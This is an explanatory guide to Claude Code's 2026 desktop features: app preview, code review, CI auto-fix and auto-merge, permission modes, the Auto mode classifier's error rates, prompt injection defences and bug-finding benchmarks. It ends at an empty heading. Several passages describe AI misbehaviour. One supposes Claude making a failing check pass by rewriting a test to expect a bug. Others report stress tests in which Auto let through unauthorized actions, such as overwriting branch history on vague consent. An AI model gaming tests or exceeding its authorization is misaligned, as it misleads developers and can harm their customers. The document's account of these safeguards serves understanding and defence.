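# Claude Code's desktop features for running, reviewing, repairing and merging code

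## What Anthropic added in February 2026 and how code gets merged

On 20 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic updated the desktop version of Claude Code, its programming agent. The update added features for the work that comes after writing code: running the unfinished app, reviewing the changes, waiting for automated tests, fixing the problems they find, and merging the result into the accepted version of the program.

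Anthropic's announcement, *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*, covers four additions. The first is an app preview. Claude can start a dev server, a program that runs an unfinished app on the developer's own machine, and show the app inside the desktop window. It looks at the page, reads the error messages and keeps editing, so the user no longer has to open a browser and describe the screen to it. The second is a "Review code" button that makes Claude read the changes and comment beside the lines that look wrong. The third is for code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and work on code together. The app follows each proposed change there and shows whether the automated tests passed. If the user turns on two further settings, Claude also tries to fix failures and merge the change. Fourth, users can now move a Claude Code conversation from the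 terminal to the desktop app, and from there to the web or a phone.

Anthropic made all this available to "all users" on the day, but the desktop app requires a paid subscription, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product. The monitoring works only for code on GitHub, and Anthropic notes that it needs the GitHub CLI, a program for operating GitHub by typed commands, on the user's machine.

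### An agent that edits files and runs commands

Claude Code is an agent, a language model with tools that let it act. It reads and edits the files in a project folder and runs commands in the terminal, a window for controlling the computer by typing, so the programmer doesn't have to copy code from a chatbot into the right file and run it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying the result. If asked to fix failing tests, Claude might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The output of each command goes back to the model and informs the next step. The user can interrupt at any point, and a setting called the permission mode determines which actions Claude may take without asking.

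Anthropic writes that Claude can run any terminal command its user could run. Those commands include ones that start an app, save a change or fetch test results from GitHub, so a determined user could probably have assembled much of the new workflow before February by asking Claude for each step. The February update built those steps into the app, which now carries out some of them unprompted and shows the results in one window.

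Claude Code was almost exactly a year old by then. The terminal version came out as a preview on 24 February 2025, when the developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote about it on his blog. It could already edit files, write and run tests, and send code to GitHub, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. A web version followed on 20 October 2025. It ran on Anthropic's computers and could open pull requests, which are GitHub's proposals for merging code, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025). Claude Code reached the desktop app on 24 November 2025, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2025) reported that day. Its selling point then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, was that a user could run several sessions side by side, with one agent fixing bugs while another updated documentation.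 A session is one conversation with Claude Code, with its own history, project folder and changes.

### The path from an edit to a merge

In an invented example, a small online shop consists of two programs. One produces the web page where customers see their basket and pay. The other is an API server, which has no screen, stores the prices and orders, and answers requests from the page. The owner wants to let customers enter a discount code at the checkout. The code SPRING10 should take 10% off, so that a €40 basket costs €36, and an expired code should not change the price. To support this, the page needs a text box and a button, and the server needs a rule that looks up the code and calculates the new total.

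The shop keeps its code in a repository, which GitHub compares to a project's folder that also stores the history of every file. Git, an open-source program for tracking changes in text files, records that history. A repository has one or more branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The branch called main usually holds the accepted version, and in this shop whatever reaches main goes out to customers. The developer therefore creates a separate branch, `discount-code`, and works there. Edits on that branch cannot affect the live shop until someone merges them into main.

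The developer, or Claude on the developer's instructions, edits the page and the server on the new branch. To try the result, someone has to start two dev servers, one for each program, and open the page. *Desktop application*, Anthropic's manual for the app, includes a sample configuration for this kind of project, with the web page on port 3000 and the API server on port 8080. A port is a numbered address where a program listens for requests.

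If the field works, the developer reads the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. The desktop app summarizes it by counting those lines, as in +12 −1. A diff is much faster to read than two whole programs, and colleagues will look at it later too. The developer then commits the change. A commit is a saved change with a unique ID, an author, a time and usually a short message, here perhaps "Add discount codes to checkout". Everything so far has happened on one machine. A push sends the commits to the copy of the repository on GitHub, where the rest of the team can see them.

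Next the developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposal on GitHub to merge one branch into another. It includes a description of the change and has its own page for discussion. In GitHub flow, the workflow GitHub teaches newcomers, automated checks run on the PR and other people review it before anyone merges it.

The automated part is continuous integration (CI), which runs builds and tests each time somebody pushes code. A CI run can include style checkers, security checks and functional tests, as GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains, and each result appears on the PR as a check. Suppose the shop has three checks, which build both programs, check the code's style and run the tests. The discount branch passes the first two but fails the tests, because an old test expects the server to answer a checkout request with the total alone, and the answer now also contains the discount. The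 failed check doesn't show whether the new answer is a mistake or the old test is out of date. GitHub writes only that when a test fails, one of the changes "may have caused the failure". Somebody has to work out which is wrong, then commit a repair and push it, which starts the checks again.

A colleague reviews the PR by reading the diff, commenting on particular lines, and either approving it or asking for changes. In the shop, the colleague might notice that no test tries an expired code. CI would never report that gap, because it runs only the tests that exist.

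Some repositories require approval and passing checks before a PR can merge, and others don't. An administrator sets these requirements through branch protection rules. The shop could require one approving review and a passing test suite, which would make the test suite a required check. GitHub's *About protected branches* says that collaborators can merge at any time if a repository has no required checks, so a failed test there doesn't block a merge.

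Merging applies the branch's changes to main. A squash merge first combines all the branch's commits into one, so main's history shows the discount field as a single change, without the repairs behind it. If a colleague has changed the same line of the same file in the meantime, there is a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve before the merge can go ahead. If the discount field turns out to overcharge people, the developer can revert the merge by having GitHub open a new PR that undoes it.

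### What changed on that path

The table compares the desktop app, as Anthropic announced it in February 2026, with what developers did before. The last column shows what has to happen for each feature to run.

| Step | Before the update | With the update | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | The developer, or Claude on request | No change | A request |
| Try the running app | The developer starts the dev servers, looks at the page and describes any fault to Claude | Claude starts the servers, looks at the page and corrects faults | On by default (auto-verify) |
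| Read the diff before pushing | The developer | Claude can add comments beside the lines | The "Review code" button |
| Commit, push, open the PR | The developer, or Claude on request | No change | A request |
| Watch the checks | The developer looks on GitHub | The app tracks the results | Starts once the PR is open |
| Repair a failed check | The developer reads the error, alone or with Claude's help | Claude reads the error and tries a repair | The user must switch on auto-fix |
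| Approve the PR | A colleague | No change | A colleague |
| Merge | A person clicks the button, or GitHub merges automatically | Claude tries to merge once all checks pass | The user must switch on auto-merge |

If the update helps developers, most of the benefit should come from no longer having to keep checking CI, which can take a while. Anthropic describes a developer who opens a PR, starts another task, and returns to find the first PR ready to merge or already merged.

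Merging is the least novel of these features. GitHub has let people set a PR to merge automatically since 4 February 2021, when it announced the feature in *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021). GitHub holds the PR until all required reviews and checks have passed, according to its *Automatically merging a pull request*. In the current version of Anthropic's product, the switch is called "Merge when ready", and Anthropic explains that it turns on GitHub's own auto-merge, so GitHub now performs the merge instead of Claude.

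Two other features have changed since February. Users now start a review by typing `/code-review`, and auto-fix in a session on the user's own machine also responds to comments from certain other people on the PR.

The update left approval to people. If the shop requires an approving review, the discount PR waits for the colleague even after every check has passed. Without that requirement, the code can auto-merge and reach customers before anyone but its author has read it, and even the author may have read very little of it.

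### How much happens without anyone asking

Auto-verify is on by default. After editing files, Claude takes screenshots of the running app, looks for errors and is supposed to confirm that the change works before it finishes its reply. Anthropic writes that users can turn this off for a project from a menu or by adding a line to the project's configuration file. Auto-fix and auto-merge are off until the user turns them on. Auto-merge also works only if the repository's GitHub settings allow it.

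Anthropic gives no reason for treating the features differently, but the defaults match how widely a mistake would spread. Auto-verify works on the developer's machine, where a wrong click does little harm as long as the app is using test data. A fix for a failed check has to go into a pull request on GitHub, which colleagues may already be reading. A merge changes the main branch, and in the shop's case that change reaches customers.

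With the default settings, a developer at the shop gets fairly modest automation. Claude tries the discount field in the running page and fixes any problems it finds. After the developer opens the PR, the app shows that the test check has failed. The check stays red until the developer fixes the problem, asks Claude to fix it, or turns on auto-fix.

Even with the switches on, Anthropic promises only that Claude will try. It writes that Claude "automatically attempts to fix any CI failures it detects" and "will also attempt to merge PRs once all checks pass". The Decoder's short news item on the release, *Anthropic updates Claude Code with desktop features*, says that Claude "automatically fixes CI errors" and can also merge without help after a successful test run, but it mentions neither switch. Its description of merging is accurate for a user who has turned auto-merge on, but it overstates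 the CI repairs, since an attempted repair can fail and leave the check red. A repair can also turn the check green without correcting the code. If the server's new answer really was a mistake, for example, Claude could rewrite the old test to expect it. The Decoder's report that Claude can spot errors in the preview and fix them "on its own" is more accurate, because auto-verify runs without the user asking for it.

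Both journalists and Anthropic have used the looser wording. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*, says that Claude reruns the tests "until everything passes" and "commits fixes automatically", which is stronger than anything in the company's announcement. The announcement's wording is the closest to how the settings work, though Anthropic gave no figure there for how often the attempts succeed.

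## Choosing where Claude runs and what it may do without asking

Before typing the first request, the shop's developer chooses where the session runs and which permission mode it uses. The location largely determines which files, passwords and networks Claude can reach, and the mode determines how much Claude can do with them without a person's approval.

### The user's machine, the cloud or a remote machine

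A Local session runs on the developer's own machine and works directly on the files there. Claude can run any command the developer could, so it can in principle also reach their other projects and saved passwords. Anthropic notes that local sessions send the conversation and the code Claude needs as context to a model provider, which is Anthropic itself unless the developer's company has arranged otherwise.

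A Cloud session normally runs on a computer that Anthropic manages. It works on a copy of the repository, usually downloaded from GitHub, so it can't reach the rest of the developer's disk. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a cloud session can open any repository that the connected GitHub account can see, even if the organization installed Claude's GitHub app on only a few of them. If the shop's developer still has access to a former client's code, the session does too. Restricting the account's access on GitHub prevents this.

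The developer can also connect to a remote machine over SSH, a standard way of logging in to another computer. Claude can then use that machine's files and tools, which helps if a project needs special hardware or is already on a server. Windows users can also choose WSL, which runs the session in a Linux system on their own PC.

Cloud sessions continue after the user closes the app or shuts the laptop, so they suit a long test run or a large reorganization of the code. Anthropic promises this only for cloud sessions, so it is safer to keep the app open when using another environment. Local suits the discount field because the job is short and requires looking at the page.

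### A separate copy of the project for each session

Suppose the developer starts a second session to correct the delivery form while Claude is still working on discounts. In a shared folder, the two sessions could overwrite each other's edits, and changes from either could cause a test to fail. To avoid this, the app gives each session its own Git worktree, an extra working copy of the project with its own branch but the same underlying history. By default, the app keeps these worktrees in the project's `.claude/worktrees` folder. Archiving a session removes its worktree.

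A new worktree lacks the files that Git ignores. These often include `.env`, where many projects keep passwords and settings. Without it, the shop's API server might not start, and Claude could waste time looking for a fault in the code. The developer can list such files in `.worktreeinclude`, and the app will copy them. Worktrees separate only files, so if both sessions use the same test database, one can still spoil the other's data.

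### Moving a session between terminal, desktop and web

To move a conversation from the terminal to the desktop app, the user types `/desktop`. Claude saves the session, opens it in the app and closes the terminal version. This works on macOS and most Windows PCs for users signed in with a Claude subscription.

The app's "Continue in" menu can move a local session to the web. The app pushes the branch to GitHub, summarizes the conversation and starts a new cloud session. The developer has to commit any changes first and can't move SSH sessions this way.

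`claude --teleport` brings a cloud session into the terminal with its branch and full history. This creates a second copy of the session, so new work in the terminal doesn't appear in the cloud session.

A developer cannot move an existing terminal session directly to the web. The `--cloud` option starts a new session with a new task instead. That session takes its code from GitHub, so it lacks any commits the developer hasn't pushed.

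If GitHub access isn't available, `--cloud` uploads the repository itself, including its history and uncommitted changes. On most systems, Anthropic holds back uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys. In worktrees, however, `--cloud` uploads those changes too, and Claude Code only lists the files. Any password committed earlier is still uploaded because it is in the history.

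### The five permission modes

The table gives the modes as Anthropic currently names them in the desktop app.

| Mode | What Claude does without asking | When it is sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads and searches files | Unfamiliar code, or a change where every command matters |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs simple file commands, such as creating a folder | Routine work on a branch, if someone will read the diff |
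| Plan | Reads files and runs commands to explore, then proposes a plan without editing the source code | Larger tasks where the approach is still open |
| Auto | Anything that an automatic safety check lets through | Longer tasks where constant questions would hold up the work |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Only inside a container or virtual machine, a sealed-off system that can be thrown away |

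The environment limits which modes are available. Cloud sessions offer Accept edits, Plan and Auto, but not Manual or Bypass. Users can switch modes at any time, and the app remembers their choice for each folder, except for Plan, which lasts only for the session.

Auto has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions since August 2026, unless the user or an administrator has set another mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the switch with data on how people respond to permission prompts and plans. They approve 97% of requests to run a command or make an edit, but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in Bypass, which avoids the prompts altogether. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the contrast with plans suggests that people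 read plans and approve commands without reading them.

### The discount code in Manual and in Auto

The developer writes: "Add a discount-code field to the checkout, test it, and open a pull request." In Manual, if each part of the change fits in one file and the developer has no saved approvals, Claude stops at these points:

1. before editing the checkout page
2. before editing the server's price calculation
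3. before adding a test for the code SPRING10
4. before running the tests
5. before committing
6. before pushing the branch
7. before opening the pull request

The developer accepts or rejects a diff for each of the three edits. If the tests fail, each repair adds another edit to approve and another test run. Auto-verify can view the shop's page without a prompt for the site, because Anthropic exempts local dev servers from the approvals that outside websites need. Accept edits would remove the first three stops and leave the other four.

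In Auto, Claude would normally get from the request to the pull request without stopping. The edits go ahead unchecked because they are inside the project folder. The test command and the commit both go through the safety check. Pushing to the session's own branch is a standard exception to the rules against risky actions. Before a push or a pull request, the check also covers whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

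But the check is meant to stop Claude if it decides that the discount codes need a new database table and tries to create it in the live shop. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes a similar attempt. Claude would see the reason for the refusal, then look for a safer route, such as a test database, or ask the developer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

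Auto's safety check doesn't assess whether the code is correct, so it isn't designed to catch a server bug that takes 10% off twice and charges €32.40 for the €40 basket. In Manual, the developer at least sees the faulty line before it goes into the file.

### How Auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains which actions skip the check. Claude can always read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because people can review those edits through Git. Narrow rules that the user has set up, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Auto suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let almost any command through.

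A classifier, which is a second language model, allows or blocks each shell command, web request, use of an outside tool and change elsewhere on the disk. In March the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the actions Claude has taken or proposes to take. Anthropic leaves out Claude's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to make a bad decision. It also leaves out the files and web pages Claude has read, because they could contain hostile text.

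The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, the second reviews the same material, but reasons before answering. This takes more computation but removes most of the false alarms.

Both stages apply more than twenty default rules. These cover destroying data or sending it to outsiders, weakening security, using code or credentials that Claude has no reason to trust, and bypassing review, for instance by pushing straight to main. If a rule applies, the classifier checks for an exception and then for the user's consent, which it is supposed to interpret narrowly. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorize a fix.

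Anthropic has since tightened this. By August, the classifier was designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, whatever the user said in the conversation. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave Auto or run the command themselves. The classifier now also receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

### How often the classifier is wrong

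For the March figures, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions, compared with the 8.5% that the first stage alone would have blocked.

Misses are harder to measure, because someone first has to find dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and the collection can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

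In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test with a much worse result. The testers gave Claude 128 variants of four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, varying how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and it blocked 20% of the legitimate ones.

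Those rates shouldn't be applied to everyday work, since the testers built the scenarios to probe the limits of a user's permission. But the tests exposed a gap in the design. By the article's figures, Auto never sent 51 of the 115 missed actions to the classifier, because it exempts that kind of action. Even among the actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70%. Anthropic's 17% therefore looks like a poor guide to maintenance work with vague instructions.

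In August Anthropic published a comparison of Auto with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Auto blocked 89% of the same commands. The share of commands that testers caught also fell with practice, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

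The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful than the shop's developer would be. Still, the gap is so large that I expect Auto to do better than a person who clicks through prompts out of habit, though it may not do better than someone who reads every command. In March Anthropic called Auto "arguably a regression" for such users, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

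Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions and people may choose manual approval for their riskier tasks.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak spots, so the 7% is a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

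### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request and the material it reads for the task as text in the same conversation. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in a web page, a log or a comment, and the model takes it for an instruction although it doesn't come from the user. At the shop, Claude might come across such text while looking up how a payment library works, or in a comment on the pull request, which is why it matters whose comments Claude reads. The damage depends largely on the permission mode, because the developer would still see the resulting command before it ran in Manual, while usually nobody would in Bypass.

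Auto has two safeguards against this. First, a separate check scans files, web pages and command output before Claude receives them. If something looks like an attempt to take control, the check still passes it on, but adds a warning that the content is suspect and that Claude should stick to the user's request. Second, if the text misleads Claude, the resulting action has to pass the classifier, which hasn't read that text. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier here too, so misleading text could still put bad code into the diff.

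The most recent success rates for prompt injection attacks come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the card's 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

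Anthropic also commissioned a test of Auto mode from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5. In Bypass, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models rather than from Auto mode.

These are good results, but they don't establish that the risk is zero. Ten runs of one scenario provide much less evidence than runs of ten different scenarios, and with only 72 scenarios, a success rate of a few percent on other attacks remains possible. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against the current one might succeed more often.

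### What an administrator can control

Organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans can restrict all this centrally, through a web console or a settings file that users can't override. The table lists the main controls Anthropic describes, with the remaining risk in the last column.

| Control | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off Claude Code in the desktop app or on the web | Users lose access there | Each switch covers only one way of using Claude Code |
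| Disable Bypass | Users can't turn off the permission checks wholesale | In Manual, a broad personal rule can still allow almost any command |
| Disable Auto | Users have to approve commands themselves | People who approve out of habit |
| Keep Auto and adjust its rules | The classifier follows the organization's own list of what to trust and block | The classifier's misses, and edits that skip it |
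| Block outside websites in the app's browser, or only Claude's tools on them | Claude can't read or act on those pages there | Hostile text in files, logs and comments |
| Turn off local sessions | Desktop sessions run in the cloud or over SSH | Cloud sessions can open every repository the GitHub account can see |
| Allow only approved SSH machines | The desktop app connects to no others | The terminal version ignores the list, and Claude can still run `ssh` as a command |

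Administrators can also fix the default mode, limit which models people use, and control the app's updates through their usual device management.

A policy can easily miss some sessions. A settings file on employees' laptops applies to local sessions but not to cloud sessions, which take their rules from the web console. An SSH session reads the file on the remote machine. If the shop's administrator disables Bypass only on the laptops, someone who connects to a server without that file may still be able to use it. A small error in the file can also leave a rule unenforced. The app ignores the setting that blocks outside websites if the administrator puts its value, `true`, in quotation marks.

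Connectors link Claude to services such as Slack or Google Calendar. In local and SSH sessions, the app passes on each user's connectors directly, and the settings for other outside tools don't affect them. An organization that wants to block a connector's tools has to use a separate control. GitHub's branch protection still determines whether a merge needs approval.

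## Running the app and having Claude check its own changes

After Claude edits the checkout page and the server's price calculation, auto-verify makes it test the result before reporting back. Claude usually starts the dev servers on its own and opens the shop in the Browser pane, a web browser inside the desktop app. The developer can watch the check there or try the page by hand.

### From an edit to a checked page

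For the discount field, a full round of checking could go like this:

1. Claude edits the page or the server.
2. It starts both dev servers, unless they are already running, and opens the checkout.
3. It takes a screenshot, which shows the page as a customer would see it.
4. It inspects the DOM, the browser's internal model of the page, which contains every element with its text and state.
5. It types SPRING10 into the new field and clicks "Apply".
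6. It reads the browser console, where errors from the page appear, and the server's logs.
7. If it finds a fault, it edits the code and repeats the steps.

Anthropic's manual lists these actions but doesn't set an order or a minimum number, so a small change may get little more than a screenshot. A thorough check needs several of the actions. A screenshot can show that the button covers the total, which is hard to work out from the DOM. The DOM gives the total as exact text, so Claude doesn't have to read the digits from an image. The console and the logs record errors that don't appear on the page.

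Claude can also check a server that has no web page by sending it requests and reading the responses. In the shop, it could request the total for a €40 basket directly from the API server.

If the developer dislikes something, they can select the element in the preview and tell Claude what to change, which is easier than describing where it is. For work on appearance, Anthropic's online course lesson *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends also giving Claude the designer's mock-up of the finished page. Claude then compares its screenshot with the mock-up and adjusts the code, which normally takes two or three rounds.

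### Telling Claude how to start the shop

Claude works out how to start the app from the project's files and saves the answer in `.claude/launch.json`, inside the folder that the developer selected for the session. The developer can correct the file by hand. For the shop it might contain this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.0.1",
  "autoVerify": true,
  "configurations": [
    {
      "name": "shop-page",
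      "runtimeExecutable": "npm",
      "runtimeArgs": ["run", "dev"],
      "cwd": "web",
      "port": 3000,
      "autoPort": true
    },
    {
      "name": "shop-api",
      "runtimeExecutable": "npm",
      "runtimeArgs": ["run", "start"],
      "cwd": "api",
      "env": { "NODE_ENV": "development" },
      "port": 8080,
      "autoPort": false
    }
  ]
}
```

Each entry under `configurations` describes one server. The two `runtime` fields form the command that starts it, here `npm run dev` for the page (npm is a common tool for running JavaScript projects). `cwd` is the working directory, the subfolder where the command runs. `env` holds environment variables, settings a program reads when it starts. `autoVerify` applies to the whole project, and the line is needed only if the developer changes it to `false`.

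Teams normally commit this file to the repository, so Anthropic warns against putting passwords in `env`. Passwords belong in the app's local environment editor, which encrypts them on the developer's machine and passes them to every local session and preview server. That includes sessions for other projects, so the editor is a bad place for the shop's live payment key.

The `autoPort` field controls what happens when another program is already using the port. If it is `true`, Claude picks a free port and passes the number to the server in a variable named `PORT`. If it is `false`, startup fails with an error. If the field is missing, Claude asks whether the server needs that exact port and saves the answer.

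The shop's web server can change ports because only the browser has to find it, and Claude knows which port it's using. But the page sends discount codes to `localhost:8080`, an address the developer wrote into its code, so the codes wouldn't reach the API server if it moved to port 8081.

The page can't always change ports either. Browsers stop a page on one port from reading responses from a server on another port unless that server allows it. If the shop's API allows only pages on port 3000, both entries need `"autoPort": false`. Anthropic also recommends this setting when a sign-in service sends the user back to a fixed address.

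Parallel sessions can conflict over ports, because worktrees separate files but not ports. Suppose the session working on the delivery form already has its API server on port 8080. In the discount session, the API server then fails to start, while the page moves to port 3001 and sends SPRING10 to the delivery session's server, which has no discount rule. Claude could spend a while looking for a bug in correct code. The developer can avoid this by stopping the delivery session's servers.

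An optional `url` field makes the preview open a different address, for instance if the app needs an encrypted connection even on the developer's machine. A local `url` can't include a path such as `/checkout`, so Claude has to navigate there after the shop opens. An entry with a `url` and no command attaches the preview to a server the developer has already started.

### What goes wrong with the preview

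Many failures in the preview are unrelated to the change Claude is checking. The table lists five that the shop's developer might see.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude finds no server to start | The developer selected a parent folder, and Claude doesn't detect servers in its subfolders | Start the session in the subfolder, or add an entry with the right `cwd` |
| The server runs from the developer's terminal but fails in the app, with an error about a missing key or setting | The app didn't pick up an environment variable | Add the variable in the local environment editor |
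| An error says that the port is in use, or the preview shows another version of the shop | Another session or a forgotten server holds the port | Stop that server, or let the new one move if nothing depends on its port |
| The screenshot looks the same after an edit, and Claude edits the same lines again | The dev server hasn't finished rebuilding the app | Tell Claude which log message marks the end of a build and to wait for it |
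| Test orders or emails appear in the live shop | The dev server uses the live database or live keys | Give it a test database and test keys |

Missing environment variables are easy to misdiagnose because the same command works in the developer's terminal. On a Mac, the app, when opened from the Dock, reads only the program search path and a fixed set of Claude Code variables from the shell profile, so it misses any others the developer has defined there. On Windows, the app doesn't read PowerShell profiles. Variables set in Claude Code's personal settings file reach the Claude session but not the dev servers.

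Live data is the most serious of the five. Claude tests the app by clicking buttons and filling in forms, and the app's local servers need no site approval, so Claude might click "Place order" without asking. Anthropic says Claude won't buy anything without the user's input, but it states this rule for outside websites. For the user's own app, the safeguard is to make sure an order placed during a test has no consequences.

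### Outside websites in the same browser

In July 2026, Anthropic extended the desktop browser to outside websites. Claude can now open the payment provider's documentation or an online design next to the running shop and click through it with the same tools it uses on the preview.

These sites have stricter rules than a local server. The first time Claude acts on one, the developer sees a card with the options "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". "Always allow" saves the approval for that site until the developer revokes it. Subdomains count as separate sites, so approving the payment provider's home page doesn't cover its documentation if the documentation is on its own subdomain.

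After approval, a classifier still reviews what Claude clicks and types. If it flags an action, the developer gets a prompt, even in Bypass mode. In Manual, Accept edits and Plan modes, the app also checks a list of permitted domains before Claude goes to a new site. Claude needs the developer's input before it makes a purchase, creates an account or gets past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

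The pane has its own browser profile, without the logins and history from the developer's usual browser. This limits what a prompt injection on a web page could reach. If the developer signs in to a site inside the pane, Claude can work with pages behind that login, so a test account with the payment provider is safer than the account that receives the shop's money.

### A checkout that runs and overcharges nobody

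Suppose the servers start and Claude opens the checkout, where it finds the discount field with the "Apply" button beside it. Claude enters SPRING10 and clicks the button, but the total stays at €40. The console shows an error because the page tried to format a number that doesn't exist. Claude compares the two programs and finds that the server sends the discount as `discountAmount`, while the page reads `discount`. It corrects the name and tries again. The total changes to €36, the console is empty and the screenshot looks right, so Claude reports that the field works.

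A customer who clicks "Apply" a second time pays €32.40. The server takes 10% off the current total with each click and doesn't record that the basket already has the discount. No error appears because both programs run as written.

Claude's check showed that the feature runs without errors and gives the right price after one click. The owner wanted the code to take 10% off the basket however a customer uses the checkout. To find the bug, Claude would have had to think to click twice and then recognize €32.40 as wrong, and the developer's original request doesn't help with either step.

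*Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Claude already responds to signals such as failed tests, type errors and runtime errors, but people have to check anything it can't infer from the project until someone writes it down.

### How often models notice a fault on screen

The best evidence on bugs of this kind comes from Yao, Chen and colleagues' *SWEeper-Bench* (2026). They collected 200 open-source web applications, each with a real bug that appears only after several steps, and checked every bug by hand. An agent had to find and fix the bug, given the code, the running app, a browser and one sentence naming the part of the product to examine. A second agent then used the repaired app in a browser to check whether the bug was gone and nearby features still worked.

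The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, both in Claude Code, each passed 56.5%. Almost none of the failures came from breaking something else.

Most agents failed because they didn't find the bug. On average they reached the right feature in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behavior in only 50.0%. When Yao and colleagues gave five of the agents descriptions of the bugs, each fixed about 96% of them. None of the five used a Claude model, but their results were so similar that Claude would probably do about as well.

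Claude didn't always fix a fault it saw on screen. In one app, a user could share a project board with a colleague, but the board never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. Fable 5.1 saw the empty sidebar and fixed the bug. Opus 5 saw it too, but decided the app was meant to work that way because the existing tests didn't expect the sidebar to change. At the shop, an old test written without discounts in mind could mislead Claude in the same way.

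Auto-verify has an advantage over these agents because Claude knows which feature it has just changed. In about two-thirds of the runs that reached the right feature, the agent identified the bug. That is a rough guide to how often auto-verify would catch a hidden bug. Claude should catch more of the everyday ones, because Yao and colleagues deliberately chose bugs that are hard to find. But the agents also knew that something was wrong and had up to eight hours to find it, which could make the estimate too high. Fable 5.1 worked for 28 minutes per task on average, probably much longer than a developer would want to wait after an ordinary edit.

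The study also supports having auto-verify on by default. Without an instruction to test in the browser, GPT-5.6 Luna used the browser on only 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. The instruction raised GLM's pass rate from 31.5% to 43.5%, but Luna's only from 39.5% to 42.0%, a five-task difference that could be chance. Across agents, more browser use wasn't associated with better results. Fable 5.1 used the browser in a quarter of its turns and did twice as well as Qwen 3.8 Max, which took 517 browser actions per task and passed 28.0%.

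Models also do poorly at finding bugs in apps that Claude wrote. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code build 102 demanding web apps with Claude Opus 4.6, then asked models that can read images to find the bugs. All scored below 43 on the benchmark's main measure. But when the researchers were compiling the list of bugs, their automated tester found many that human testers had missed. An automated check can therefore be useful even if it misses many bugs.

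*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports a more favorable result for a system that builds web apps from written requirements. Its testing agent rejected all 20 broken app versions it examined, but also rejected 5 of 20 working ones. With only 20 broken versions, the true miss rate could still plausibly be around 15%. The system also generates test cases from the requirements, which removes much of the difficulty that the SWEeper-Bench agents faced. Its developers call the false alarms safe because they only cause an unnecessary round of repairs, but a repair can break working code.

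Claude may miss some problems because it misreads screenshots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

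Kelly and colleagues used single questions rather than tests of a running app, and they chose ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The 73% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean that models misread most images. The result is still a reason not to rely on one good-looking screenshot. The text in the DOM is better evidence of the shop's total than the picture is.

### Giving Claude something to check against

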